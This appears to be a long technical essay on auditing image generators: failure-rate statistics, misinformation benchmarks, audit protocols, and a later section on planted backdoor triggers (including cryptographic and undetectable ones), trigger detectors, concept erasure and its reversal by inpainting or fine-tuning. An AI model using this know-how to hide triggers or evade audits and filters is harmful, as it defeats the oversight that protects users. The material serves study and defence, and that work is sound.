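Repeating the same prompts is a good way to detect change, because differences between prompts cancel out. A single prompt is weak evidence, however, because a generator that refuses a request half the time has a one in four chance of refusing it in April and complying in October without having changed. The usual remedy is to look only at the prompts whose outcome changed. If 12 of 100 prompts changed and ten of those moved from refusal to compliance, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the safeguard has probably weakened.

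Once a study is public, a company could improve its model only on the themes the study tested, and repeating the same prompts wouldn't reveal this. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its findings in August. OpenAI's improvement may well be general, but only new prompts could show that it extends beyond the themes in the study.

Two of Ahmed's examples show what else the stated distribution should include. In the spring, a slower ChatGPT model declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. It offered a version watermarked as fictional and refused to remove the watermark. The fast version of ChatGPT removed the watermark on request, though OpenAI has since fixed this. A failure rate measured only on the slower model would have missed that failure, so a provider should sample settings in proportion to how often its users choose them. In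 the other example, the video and image service Runway drew someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed and colleagues uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Runway's test looks like a partial success, and Gemini's failure would appear only in a sample that included requests to edit uploaded pictures.

### NewsGuard's tests of OpenAI's generator

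In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, asked OpenAI's new image generator for fake, disparaging pictures of candidates in the US midterm elections. The generator complied in 80% of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*. In another NewsGuard test, described in *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, the generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. NewsGuard chose the requests and judged the pictures in both tests.

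How much an 80% rate reveals depends on the number of requests behind it. Eight failures in ten tests give a 95% interval from 44% to 97%, while 80 in 100 give 71% to 87%. NewsGuard's samples have tended to be small. Its test of Google's Nano Banana Pro used 30 false claims, five on each of six topics. In August 2024, NewsGuard gave three generators 20 prompts each, derived from its own database of false narratives:

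| Generator, August 2024 | Produced a misleading image | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| Midjourney | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% |
| DALL-E | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |

Twenty prompts were enough to show that Grok was worse than DALL-E on requests of this kind, but Midjourney's rank is uncertain because its interval overlaps both of the others. Samples this small provide even weaker evidence that a generator rarely fails. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest. If a generator had refused all fifteen requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 18%.

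An older test shows how clustering affects these intervals. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 election prompts on each of four generators, and it reported failures in 41% of the 160 tests in *Fake Image Factories*. At least two researchers had to agree that a picture looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. If the 160 tests are treated as independent, the interval is about 34% to 49%. But the generators shared the same prompts, and if each prompt had tended to succeed or fail on all four, the interval would be closer to 26% to 58%.

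### A benchmark of 10,000 false claims

In *False Claims, Credible Images* (October 2026), the largest test of this kind so far, Ye, Li and colleagues asked four commercial generators to present false statements as credible evidence. The statements covered ten subjects, including elections, health, crime and the economy. The requested formats included a newspaper page, a television broadcast, an official document and a chat record.

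A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote most of the 1,586 candidate claims, and the researchers collected or wrote 239 by hand. Five people checked that each claim was false, specific, plausible and about a real person, place or organisation. The researchers removed near-duplicates and chose 100 claims for each subject. They then used fixed templates to turn each claim into ten prompts, one per format, for a total of 10,000 prompts per generator. An automated evaluator scored whether each picture conveyed the false claim and looked credible.

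Ye and colleagues also asked each generator directly whether the claims were false. In the table, the narrower interval treats the 10,000 prompts as independent. The wider one allows for all ten formats of a claim succeeding or failing together, which would leave only 1,000 independent tests.

| Generator | Recognised claim as false | Made the fake | 95% interval, 10,000 tests | 95% interval, 1,000 tests |
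|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.43% | 89.43% | 88.8% to 90.0% | 87.5% to 91.3% |
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 77.01% | 76.2% to 77.8% | 74.4% to 79.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.91% | 73.20% | 72.3% to 74.1% | 70.5% to 75.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.82% | 54.8% to 56.8% | 52.7% to 58.9% |

Sampling error is small here even under the cautious assumption. The larger uncertainty is about what the rates measure. A failed attempt at a fake may be a refusal or a picture that didn't convey the claim properly, so a generator with poor lettering would look safer than it is. The evaluator's errors add to this uncertainty, and running 10,000 tests doesn't reduce them.

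GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false but still drew most of them. Ye and colleagues propose making the generator check the facts before it draws. A provider could presumably do something similar by having its own language model check prompts before they reach the generator, but the benchmark contains only clearly false claims, while real users also ask about disputed or very recent events.

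### From hand-picked requests to ordinary use

None of these tests estimates how often an ordinary user receives a harmful image. Researchers chose every prompt because it asked for something deceptive. Ye and colleagues also gave each subject and format equal weight, and there is no reason to expect users to request them equally often. Notebookcheck reported that the German newsroom CORRECTIV has warned against reading its 2026 test as an overall verdict on the models it covered, because different prompts or news outlets could lead to different results.

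A provider can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate on a benchmark if it knows how often users make the kind of request the benchmark tests. If one request in 10,000 asks for a fake news picture and the generator complies 77% of the time, a service that makes 10 million images a day will get 1,000 such requests and produce 770 fakes. The failure rate for this kind of harm is then 77% on the benchmark and 0.0077% in ordinary use. Both figures are correct. The benchmark rate greatly overstates how often most users will see a fake, but it is the one that shows how likely the generator is to comply when someone asks for one.

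Usually only the company running the service can measure the share of such requests. Greene et al. (2025) cite OpenAI's statement that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets in the month before the 2024 US election. This figure shows that people make these requests in large numbers, but it doesn't give a rate without the total number of requests or the number that got through.

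A sensible test plan separates ordinary requests from adversarial ones. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), a study of text chatbots, used 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial prompts for each state, with 400 responses from each of six models. An image provider could similarly test a random sample of logged requests and a separate set of attacks, and report a failure rate for each. A combined rate would depend mainly on how many attacks the testers included.

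A sample of logged requests also goes out of date. In February 2026, Google's AI search began returning only links for election queries in incognito mode, so States United's 2025 results for Google partly stopped applying. Random sampling from the logs is also very unlikely to catch a trigger that no user has typed yet.

### Sharing the work through interactive proofs

Large samples are expensive, especially when people have to judge the pictures. A model supplier could do most of that work, but the provider would then need a reason to believe the result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies protocols in which an auditor with few resources checks a claim by a supplier it doesn't trust.

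The simplest version is spot-checking. A supplier claims that its generator fails on 20% of some set of requests, and the auditor wants to catch the supplier if the claim is wrong by more than a tolerance g of one percentage point. Working alone, the auditor would need a number of tests of order 1/g², or about 10,000, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With the supplier's help, the procedure runs as follows:

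1. The auditor draws about 10,000 prompts from the distribution and sends them to the supplier.
2. The supplier runs and judges all of them, and returns 10,000 labels of harmful or harmless.
3. The auditor checks that the labels average 20%.
4. The auditor picks about 300 of the prompts at random, runs and judges those itself, and rejects the claim if any label is wrong.

To move the average by one point, the supplier would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 labels, and 300 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The number of evaluations the auditor needs therefore grows only as 1/g. A full proof must also allow for chance differences between the sample and the distribution, which changes the constants. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations in any protocol of this type. They also design a version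 in which the supplier sends less data, but describe the saving as minor when the auditor has to send the whole sample of prompts anyway.

The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 prompts. Couteau and colleagues prove that interaction cannot avoid this when the prompts come from real use and the rate is well away from 0% and 100%. If a program generates the prompts from random seeds, the auditor and provider can agree on the seeds, for example from a lottery draw, and the auditor needs to generate only on the order of 1/g prompts. The result then applies only to the program's artificial prompts.

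Interactive proofs seem to save few tests on the claim that matters most to an image provider, which is that failures are rare. When they are, the provider can already show that the rate is below 0.1% by running 3,000 tests of its own without a failure, and that number is of order 1/g if g is 0.1%. Interactive proofs are more useful for rates in the middle of the range, such as the share of false claims that a generator will illustrate or the share of its portraits that show women.

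If the auditor and the supplier honestly disagree about the labels of 2% of images, the auditor would reject an honest supplier at step 4 almost every time. Couteau and colleagues give a more tolerant protocol, but it works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement, so with 2% disagreement the auditor could not detect an error of four points or less. At a tolerance of five points, the number of evaluations rises from 20 to 500, ignoring constants.

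The supplier must finish training the model before anyone collects the prompts and leave it unmodified throughout the audit, because otherwise it could tune the model to the sample. It must also commit to its labels before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The protocol assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. An image generator meets that condition only if the random seed is part of the input and the supplier lets the auditor set it. Otherwise, the auditor may get a harmful picture from a prompt that the supplier honestly labelled harmless.

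### Evidence packages for fairness audits

The other way to share the work is for the supplier to hand over records of its own runs. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies this to demographic bias. For a neutral prompt such as "A portrait photo of a lawyer", it measures how far the share of people who look male is from a reference value, such as one half. This difference can change with the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt, so a model that looks balanced at one setting may be skewed at another.

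The supplier runs an agreed procedure and submits the half-finished images from each run, the prompts, guidance scales, random seeds and sampler settings, and a record of which model produced the images. The auditor checks that the submission follows the procedure. It then trains a small model on part of the evidence to predict the outcome at different guidance scales, and tests those predictions on the rest. If the predictions are accurate, the auditor can examine many settings without generating more images.

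Rahman and colleagues also give an interval for direct measurement. With N images at each of K guidance scales, the largest gap across all the scales lies within

√( ln(2K / α) / (2N) )

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expected value. For five scales, 1,000 images at each and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.1 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 26,500 images at each scale, which explains the interest in a cheaper substitute.

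The audit has three possible verdicts. If the agreed tolerance is ten points and the largest measured gap is four, the interval ends at 9.1, which supports the fairness claim. If the gap is 16 points, the interval starts at 10.9, which is a violation. If the gap is 12 points, the interval runs from 6.9 to 17.1, and the audit is inconclusive. Reports on harmful images would also benefit from an inconclusive verdict, since a small test with no failures often doesn't settle the question.

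The interval covers only chance variation between runs, not errors by the classifier that judges how people in the pictures look or by the auditor's small predictive model. Rahman and colleagues prove that the predictive model gives the right answer if it has accurately learned the distribution of the evidence and certain causal conditions hold. The auditor has to judge from the held-out runs how nearly both requirements are met.

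The supplier commits to more here than in an interactive proof. It must fix the prompts, scales, seeds and settings in advance, disclose intermediate images that a commercial API does not normally return, and document where the model came from. The seeds are particularly important because a supplier free to choose them could generate many more images than it needed and submit a balanced selection. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seeds itself. If it can also run the model with those seeds, it can repeat 300 random entries from the package. If 1% of the entries were false, this check would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

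## Rare and hidden behaviour that test prompts do not reach

A failure rate is an average over prompts, so it can be low even if one prompt fails every time. Suppose a generator draws something harmful whenever a request contains a certain nonsense word, and never otherwise. If one request in a million contains the word, the failure rate is 0.0001%, but the worst case, meaning the highest chance of harm from any single prompt, is 100%. Random tests can support a claim about the average but not about the worst case, which depends on every possible prompt.

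### Accidental failures and planted triggers

A rare failure can be an accident of training. For example, a generator might draw a bloody wound for an obscure medical term because the term appeared mostly beside surgical photographs in its training data. Related terms and similar wordings often fail too, so a tester who finds one such failure has some idea where to look for more.

An attacker who plants a trigger can choose an input no tester would think of typing, and can train the model to behave normally on everything else, including almost identical prompts. The attacker also decides how often the trigger appears once the service is running, so testers can infer little about its frequency in use from its frequency in tests.

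A provider can acquire a backdoored model without dealing with the attacker. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers implant backdoors during training or fine-tuning and then distribute the model as pretrained weights or a community version. Companies fine-tune it on their own data and deploy it without knowing it contains a backdoor.

A trigger hides a behaviour from tests, but an output gate can still catch it because the gate checks the finished picture. The danger is greater when the trigger causes a change that no detector is designed to find, such as a company's logo in the corner or a cat where the user asked for a dog.

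Random spot-checks miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Determined users search for those inputs, which makes accidental failures matter more.

### How many random prompts it takes to meet a trigger

Let ε be the probability that a random test prompt carries the trigger. All of m independent tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the average wait for the first hit is 1/ε tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of tests for meeting the trigger at least once with probability 1 − η:

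m = ln(1/η) / ε

The theorem states this number as a requirement, while the proof shows that it is sufficient. For small ε, the necessary and sufficient numbers are almost the same. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, but here the failure rate is known and the unknown is how many tests it takes to see a failure.

| Trigger rate in tests, ε | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance that 10,000 tests meet it |
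|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1.0% |

Ten thousand prompts is a large test for this field, but it would miss a one-in-a-million trigger 99 times out of 100. Three million tests would probably be affordable for a big company that owns its generator, but much less so for a provider that pays for every image.

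A test that sets off the trigger reveals it only if the detector flags the resulting picture. If the detector recognises 90% of triggered pictures, the number of tests in the last row of the table rises from 3 million to about 3.3 million. If the trigger merely swaps a dog for a cat, a safety detector will never flag the result, however many tests are run.

### When a trigger is rarer in tests than in use

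Srivastava's main results concern a second quantity, δ, the probability that a prompt in real use carries the trigger. δ can be far higher than ε without anyone intending harm. For example, the paper describes a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

Consider a passive auditor, who draws m prompts at random from a test distribution and has no access to real use. Take a safe generator and a second one that behaves identically except when a prompt carries the trigger. If none of the tests carries it, both generators give the same results, and the auditor has to report the same estimate for both. Yet their true risks in use differ by at least δ × L, where L is the extra harm from a triggered prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate must therefore be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for the worse of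 the two, the expected error is at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The argument just given would support a half in place of the quarter, so the published bound is conservative.

Suppose ε is one in a million, the trigger appears in 1% of real prompts and it always produces harm, so L is 1. After 10,000 tests, the bound on the expected error is about 0.25 percentage points. The auditor would probably see 10,000 clean tests and report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, while the real rate in use is 1%, more than 30 times higher. The 0.03% bound is statistically correct, but only for the test prompts.

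The theorem quantifies the assumption that test prompts resemble real ones. If the tests were a random sample of real use, δ would equal ε, and the guaranteed error in this example would drop to about one in four million.

### Choosing each prompt in the light of earlier results

An adaptive auditor studies each result before choosing the next prompt and can use any prompt at all. For this auditor, Srivastava proves that the expected error in the worst case is at least

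(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

The proof uses a hash function to choose the triggers. The function gives every possible prompt a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the prompts with numbers below ε are the triggers. The auditor cannot tell from earlier results where the remaining triggers are, so each new prompt has the same chance ε of being one, however the auditor picks it. With m prompts, the chance of finding any trigger is at most m × ε. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 carefully chosen prompts are no more likely to include a trigger than 10,000 random ones.

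This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it contains ε instead of δ. Triggers scattered at random over all prompts are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error is about one in four million, or two or three images a day for a service that makes 10 million daily. The result is therefore discouraging for trigger searches, but it is little evidence about serious harm.

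The result also depends on an unusual kind of model. Accidental failures cluster, so an adaptive tester who finds one can look for others nearby. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems describe worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The paper leaves open whether adaptive testing does better on ordinary models.

### Triggers that need a secret key

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that an adaptive auditor cannot find. The trigger relies on a trapdoor one-way function, f, which only the holder of a secret called the trapdoor can feasibly reverse. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the trigger is active when f(π) = x.

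If each part is n bits long, a random input activates the trigger with probability 1 in 2^n. At 128 bits, random testing would be practically certain to miss it. Someone with the trapdoor can take any x, reverse the function and attach the matching π, so every input in real use can carry the trigger and δ is 1. An auditor without the trapdoor, using any feasible amount of computing, can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the model is safe.

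The theorem holds only if the auditor cannot compute f, as Srivastava states. An auditor able to do so could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair, which would activate the trigger at once. The condition is demanding, because cryptographers normally assume that everyone can compute such a function in the easy direction.

An older construction by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids the problem by using digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the output that the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing other triggered inputs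 doesn't help, because a signature on one input can't be used to forge a signature on another.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the risk with a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. If the bank checks the model's accuracy on past customers, it will find nothing wrong. The company can then sell applicants a service that tells them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the model always approves the loan.

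The proof covers any classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories. It does not address image generators, but the signature check depends only on the input, so the same design would probably work for them too. The signature typically takes a few hundred bits, too many for a short English prompt, so it would have to go in a long or odd-looking prompt or an uploaded picture.

These theorems concern triggering inputs that an auditor cannot produce, whereas the impossibility results for filters concern harmful requests that a filter cannot recognise as they arrive. Both show that a dangerous model could exist, but not how often anyone builds one.

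### Does access to the weights solve the problem?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box method. The auditor uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and predicts whether a given input has activated the trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same quantity as Youden's J for an image detector. To estimate the risk in use to within a tolerance t, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to collect

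18 × ln(12/η) / (γ² × t²)

samples from real use and as many from tests. The trigger rate ε doesn't appear in this formula, and Srivastava concludes that white-box probing bypasses the barrier that black-box testing faces.

The comparison changes two things at once, however. The white-box auditor may read the model's internals and may also sample real use, while the black-box auditors may do neither. An auditor with real-use samples could ignore the internals and simply average the harm in the outputs. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper itself uses, shows that this needs only

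ln(2/η) / (2 × t²)

samples. For a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 samples. The formula for the probe gives 1.2 million with a γ of 0.9, and nearly a million with a perfect probe. Both formulas give numbers that are sufficient and may be higher than necessary, but nothing in them shows that reading the internals helped. Both methods also require the auditor to know how harmful each output was.

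Another difficulty with the probe method is that it estimates the harm from triggered inputs using test samples, which may include very few of them. If ε is one in a million, 1.2 million tests contain about one triggered input. The theorem mainly shows the value of observing real use.

Access to a model's internals could still help before launch, when there is no real use to sample. A good probe might reveal a backdoor before anyone triggers it. But it is hard to establish that a probe works without examples of the trigger, and for some models no working probe may exist. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains two standards of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from a clean one through queries alone, and white-box undetectable if this remains true when the program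 is given every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that white-box undetectable backdoors are possible for two simple types of model.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, hide a backdoor in networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input. The attacker changes only how the computer draws those numbers, and the resulting weights have almost the same distribution as weights drawn without the backdoor. Even with unlimited computing power, a test can do at most slightly better than guessing at telling them apart, and that advantage shrinks as the layer compresses the input more strongly.

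This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and construct a very different one to which the network responds in nearly the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated it on small pictures of ankle boots. This is a narrower ability than making a generator draw forbidden pictures on command, and nobody has shown that commercial image generators meet the conditions of the proof. The researchers also credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out a weakness in one of the earlier white-box backdoors, which is that people without the key can construct stronger manipulated inputs than the key provides. For now, white-box access probably helps against the backdoors that attackers use in practice, but it can't guarantee that a model has none.

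### What a provider's logs add

A provider that logs its users' prompts and images has much of the advantage that Srivastava attributes to the white-box auditor. It can sample real use, and when someone activates a trigger, even a cryptographic one, the log records the prompt and the resulting image.

The log covers only past requests, though. Srivastava shows that when an auditor uses a stand-in for real use, the estimated risk can be off by up to τ × L on top of the sampling error. Here τ is the total variation distance between the stand-in distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If an attacker who has been waiting starts sending the trigger in 1% of requests next month, an estimate from last month's log could be a full percentage point too low.

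The provider also depends on its detector to find anything in the log. Suppose a service makes 10 million pictures a day and ten of them come from a trigger. A random sample of 3,000 pictures has about a 0.3% chance of including any of the ten. A detector with 90% sensitivity, run on every picture, would flag about nine of them, but with 98% specificity it would also flag about 200,000 harmless pictures, and reviewers might never get to the nine. If all ten look alike, the detector may well miss every one.

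### Looking for triggers in prompts and pictures

Some detectors look for signs of the trigger itself, whether or not the picture is harmful. Most need access to the model's internals. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), for example, assumes no knowledge of the trigger or its effect but requires the model's parameters and intermediate responses. Two methods, UFID and BlackMirror, work from the outside.

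UFID came first. It generates pictures from several variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if they are too similar, on the assumption that a triggered prompt keeps producing nearly the same picture even when the other words change. This works well when the trigger always produces one fixed picture, but many newer attacks control only part of the picture, so the rest can still vary.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the backdoor detector UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five attacks. UFID's F1 score was 81.8% on an early attack called Rickrolling, but 5.2% on one newer attack and zero on another, and it averaged 34.5% across all five. The paper's own detector averaged 79.5%, but it tracks how the model's attention to the prompt shifts during denoising, which a provider without access to the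 model cannot see.

BlackMirror (Li, Xu et al., 2026) looks for a specific mismatch between the prompt and the picture, then checks whether it persists. For example, a user might ask for a dog sleeping on a bed near a window, in a prompt containing a trigger that makes the generator draw cats instead of dogs.

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, bed, window.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists: cat, bed, window, lamp.
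3. BlackMirror compares the two lists. The bed and the window match, so it treats them as safe. The missing dog and the unexpected cat and lamp are suspicious.
4. It writes variations of the prompt by randomly removing safe objects, which are unlikely to be part of the trigger, and generates five new pictures.
5. For each suspicious object, it asks the vision-language model whether the object is in each new picture and averages the model's confidence over the five. For a missing object, it averages the confidence that the object is still absent.
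6. If the highest average exceeds a threshold of 0.999, BlackMirror raises an alarm.

The lamp will probably disappear from some of the new pictures, because the generator added it by chance, but the cat will stay. BlackMirror runs similar checks for an inserted patch and for a change of artistic style, and treats an alarm from any of the three checks as a detection.

Li and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight attack set-ups, including replaced objects, inserted patches, changed styles and one fixed picture. For each set-up, a language model wrote 200 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. The table shows the averages. "CLIP similarity" is a simple baseline that raises an alarm when the picture as a whole matches the prompt poorly.

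| Detector | Access | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | Black-box | 95.4% | 15.1% |
| UFID | Black-box | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| CLIP similarity | Black-box | 71.9% | 42.5% |
| GrainPS (four attacks only) | White-box | 91.0% | 8.1% |
| NaviT2I | White-box | 84.8% | 9.3% |
| T2IShield | White-box | 43.2% | 45.3% |

BlackMirror found more triggered prompts than all the other methods, including those with access to the model's internals, though the two best of those raised fewer false alarms. The paper's discussion mentions false positive rates below 5% on attacks that replace objects, but its results show 14.3% and 10.3% for the two attacks it names. BlackMirror's highest false positive rate was 28.1%, on the attack that produces one fixed picture, and UFID raised no false alarms on that attack.

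UFID did much better here than in the other test, with an average F1 score of 72.3%. That is not far above the 66.7% that a detector gets by flagging every prompt when half of them contain a trigger.

BlackMirror relies mainly on its second stage to separate triggers from ordinary mistakes. Without it, the false positive rate was 93.1%, because generators often add or leave out objects even when no trigger is involved. The remaining false alarms may come partly from a generator's consistent tendencies. If a model nearly always draws a saucer under a cup, the saucer will keep appearing when the prompt changes, just as a planted object would.

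### Most alarms would be false

In the experiments, half of the prompts contained a trigger, and about 85% of BlackMirror's alarms were correct. In a real service, triggers would be far rarer. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 carries one. Among a million prompts, 100 have the trigger and BlackMirror catches about 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 15.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 151,000 prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

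95 / (95 + 151,000) = 0.06%

or roughly one in 1,600. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Showing that a detector had reached that level would take about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, and the experiments used around 100 for each attack.

Cost is another obstacle to screening all traffic, because BlackMirror needs five more pictures for each prompt it verifies, and a provider using a commercial API would have to pay for them. The method makes more sense for prompts that already look suspicious, such as those behind user complaints. If one in ten of these carried a trigger, about 41% of the alarms would be real. A provider could also group its alarms by the words or characters the prompts share, since real alarms should have the trigger in common and false ones should come from many unrelated prompts.

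BlackMirror can examine only the prompts it receives. Before launch, a provider that doesn't know the trigger can catch it only if a test prompt happens to contain it, so a one-in-a-million trigger again requires 3 million tests. The experiments also covered only known types of attack, with triggers that still work when other words in the prompt change. A signature that covers the whole prompt would stop working if BlackMirror removed a word, so the cat would disappear from the new pictures and BlackMirror would classify it as a chance mistake.

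The same fragility gives the provider a defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. If the service slightly rewrites every prompt before generating a picture, a trigger that depends on the exact wording fails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that Chew and others altered characters and words in prompts, which was very effective at stopping known triggers but could not detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input. It works only if the defender knows a limit on how much a triggered input differs from an ordinary one, and an attacker who learns the kind of noise used can design the trigger to survive it. A provider that rewrites prompts should therefore keep the details of its method secret and change them from time to time.

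## Whether a model cannot make an image or is only stopped from showing it

A generator can pass every test because no prompt contained its trigger, or because something in the service blocked the harmful pictures before anyone saw them. Suppose a provider sends 3,000 requests for fake nude pictures of a consenting tester and gets none back. The provider can conclude with 95% confidence that the service fails on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. But it can't tell whether the generator is unable to make the pictures or made thousands that a filter blocked.

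### Capability, propensity and suppression

A model has the *capability* to make a kind of image if some combination of prompt, starting noise and settings produces one. Its *propensity* is how often it does so on a stated distribution of prompts. *Suppression* is anything that keeps users from seeing images the model is capable of making, including prompt filters, output detectors and training the model to refuse. A single harmful image proves capability, but harmless ones can't rule it out, because nobody can try every prompt with every starting noise.

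Suppose two services each release a harmful picture for 0.8% of a set of attack prompts. In the first, the generator draws something harmful for 80% of the prompts and the filters stop 99% of the results. In the second, the generator does so for only 1% and the filters stop 20%. Tests from outside give the same result for both. But if the filters failed, the first service would release harmful pictures for 80% of those prompts and the second for 1%.

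| What prevented the picture | What the user may see | What the generator can still draw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A refusal | Everything it could before |
| Language model that declines the request | A refusal in ordinary text | Everything it could before |
| Output detector | A refusal or a missing image | Everything it could before |
| Training that steers the generator away | A harmless or distorted picture | Possibly the harmful picture, by another route |
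| The generator never learned the content | A harmless or distorted picture | Probably nothing harmful, until someone trains it further |

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which auditors asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images. About 70% complied, and the other 30% refused because of some kind of guardrail. The audit proved that the services that complied could make such images, but for the rest it showed only that the guardrail worked on the requests the auditors tried.

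The difference matters most when someone gets past the filters. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can easily remove the filters around it, as Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation*. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training, and some suppliers sell fine-tuning of their closed models.

A provider can switch off its own filters during a test and see what they would have blocked, but only the supplier can do this with the supplier's filters. So a provider that needs to know what the generator itself can make should ask the supplier for test results with every filter off, or at least for the number of finished images that the supplier's detector stopped.

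### Does concept erasure remove knowledge or hide it?

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained model's weights so that it stops generating a chosen concept, such as nudity. The aim is for the model to behave as if its training data had never included the concept. CivitAI, a site where people share image models, uses a form of erasure in its own web generator.

Erasure seems to lower propensity. In the DiSCO tests, far fewer attack prompts worked on ESD and RECE, two erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, than on the original. But about one in eight still worked, so the erased models had kept some of the capability, unless nearly all of the detector's flags were false alarms.

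An erased concept can also return through inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. Mai and colleagues cite *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a study by Lu and others, for the finding that inpainting can bring back nudity that developers thought they had removed. One plausible explanation is that erasure mainly breaks the link between certain words and the concept, while the visible part of the picture still gives the model enough information to fill in the rest.

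Researchers with access to a model's weights have better ways to look for hidden capabilities. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called UnlearnDiff, which searches for prompts that make a model generate an erased concept again. It adds noise to a picture of the concept and measures the model's error in removing that noise under different prompts. It then uses gradients to find changes to the prompt that would reduce the error. An outside tester has no access to the error or the gradients.

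Another test is to fine-tune both the erased model and a model that never saw the concept on examples of it, then compare how quickly they learn it. If the erased model learns much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge. The comparison is needed because a model can also learn a new concept from examples, so the concept's return alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden.

The evidence suggests that erasure often hides a concept without fully removing it. However, the DiSCO tests of erasure used an old open model, so their results may not apply to current commercial ones. A provider whose supplier has erased nudity can expect fewer harmful pictures, but shouldn't describe the model as incapable of making them. If users can edit uploaded pictures, the provider should also test edits, since text prompts alone could miss what remains of the concept.

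### Training a model without the concept

A supplier can instead remove the concept from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by training image models from scratch on filtered datasets. Removing known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the data isn't enough, because a model may combine ordinary depictions of children with adult sexual content. For ethical and legal reasons, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and tried to filter out every picture of a child.

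The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get a picture of a child wearing glasses with high probability. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so filtering had some effect. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the protection, and it could reintroduce the concept of children even if filtering had removed every picture of them. The filtered models were also worse at generating playgrounds, and at generating young women when prompted with the word "mother".

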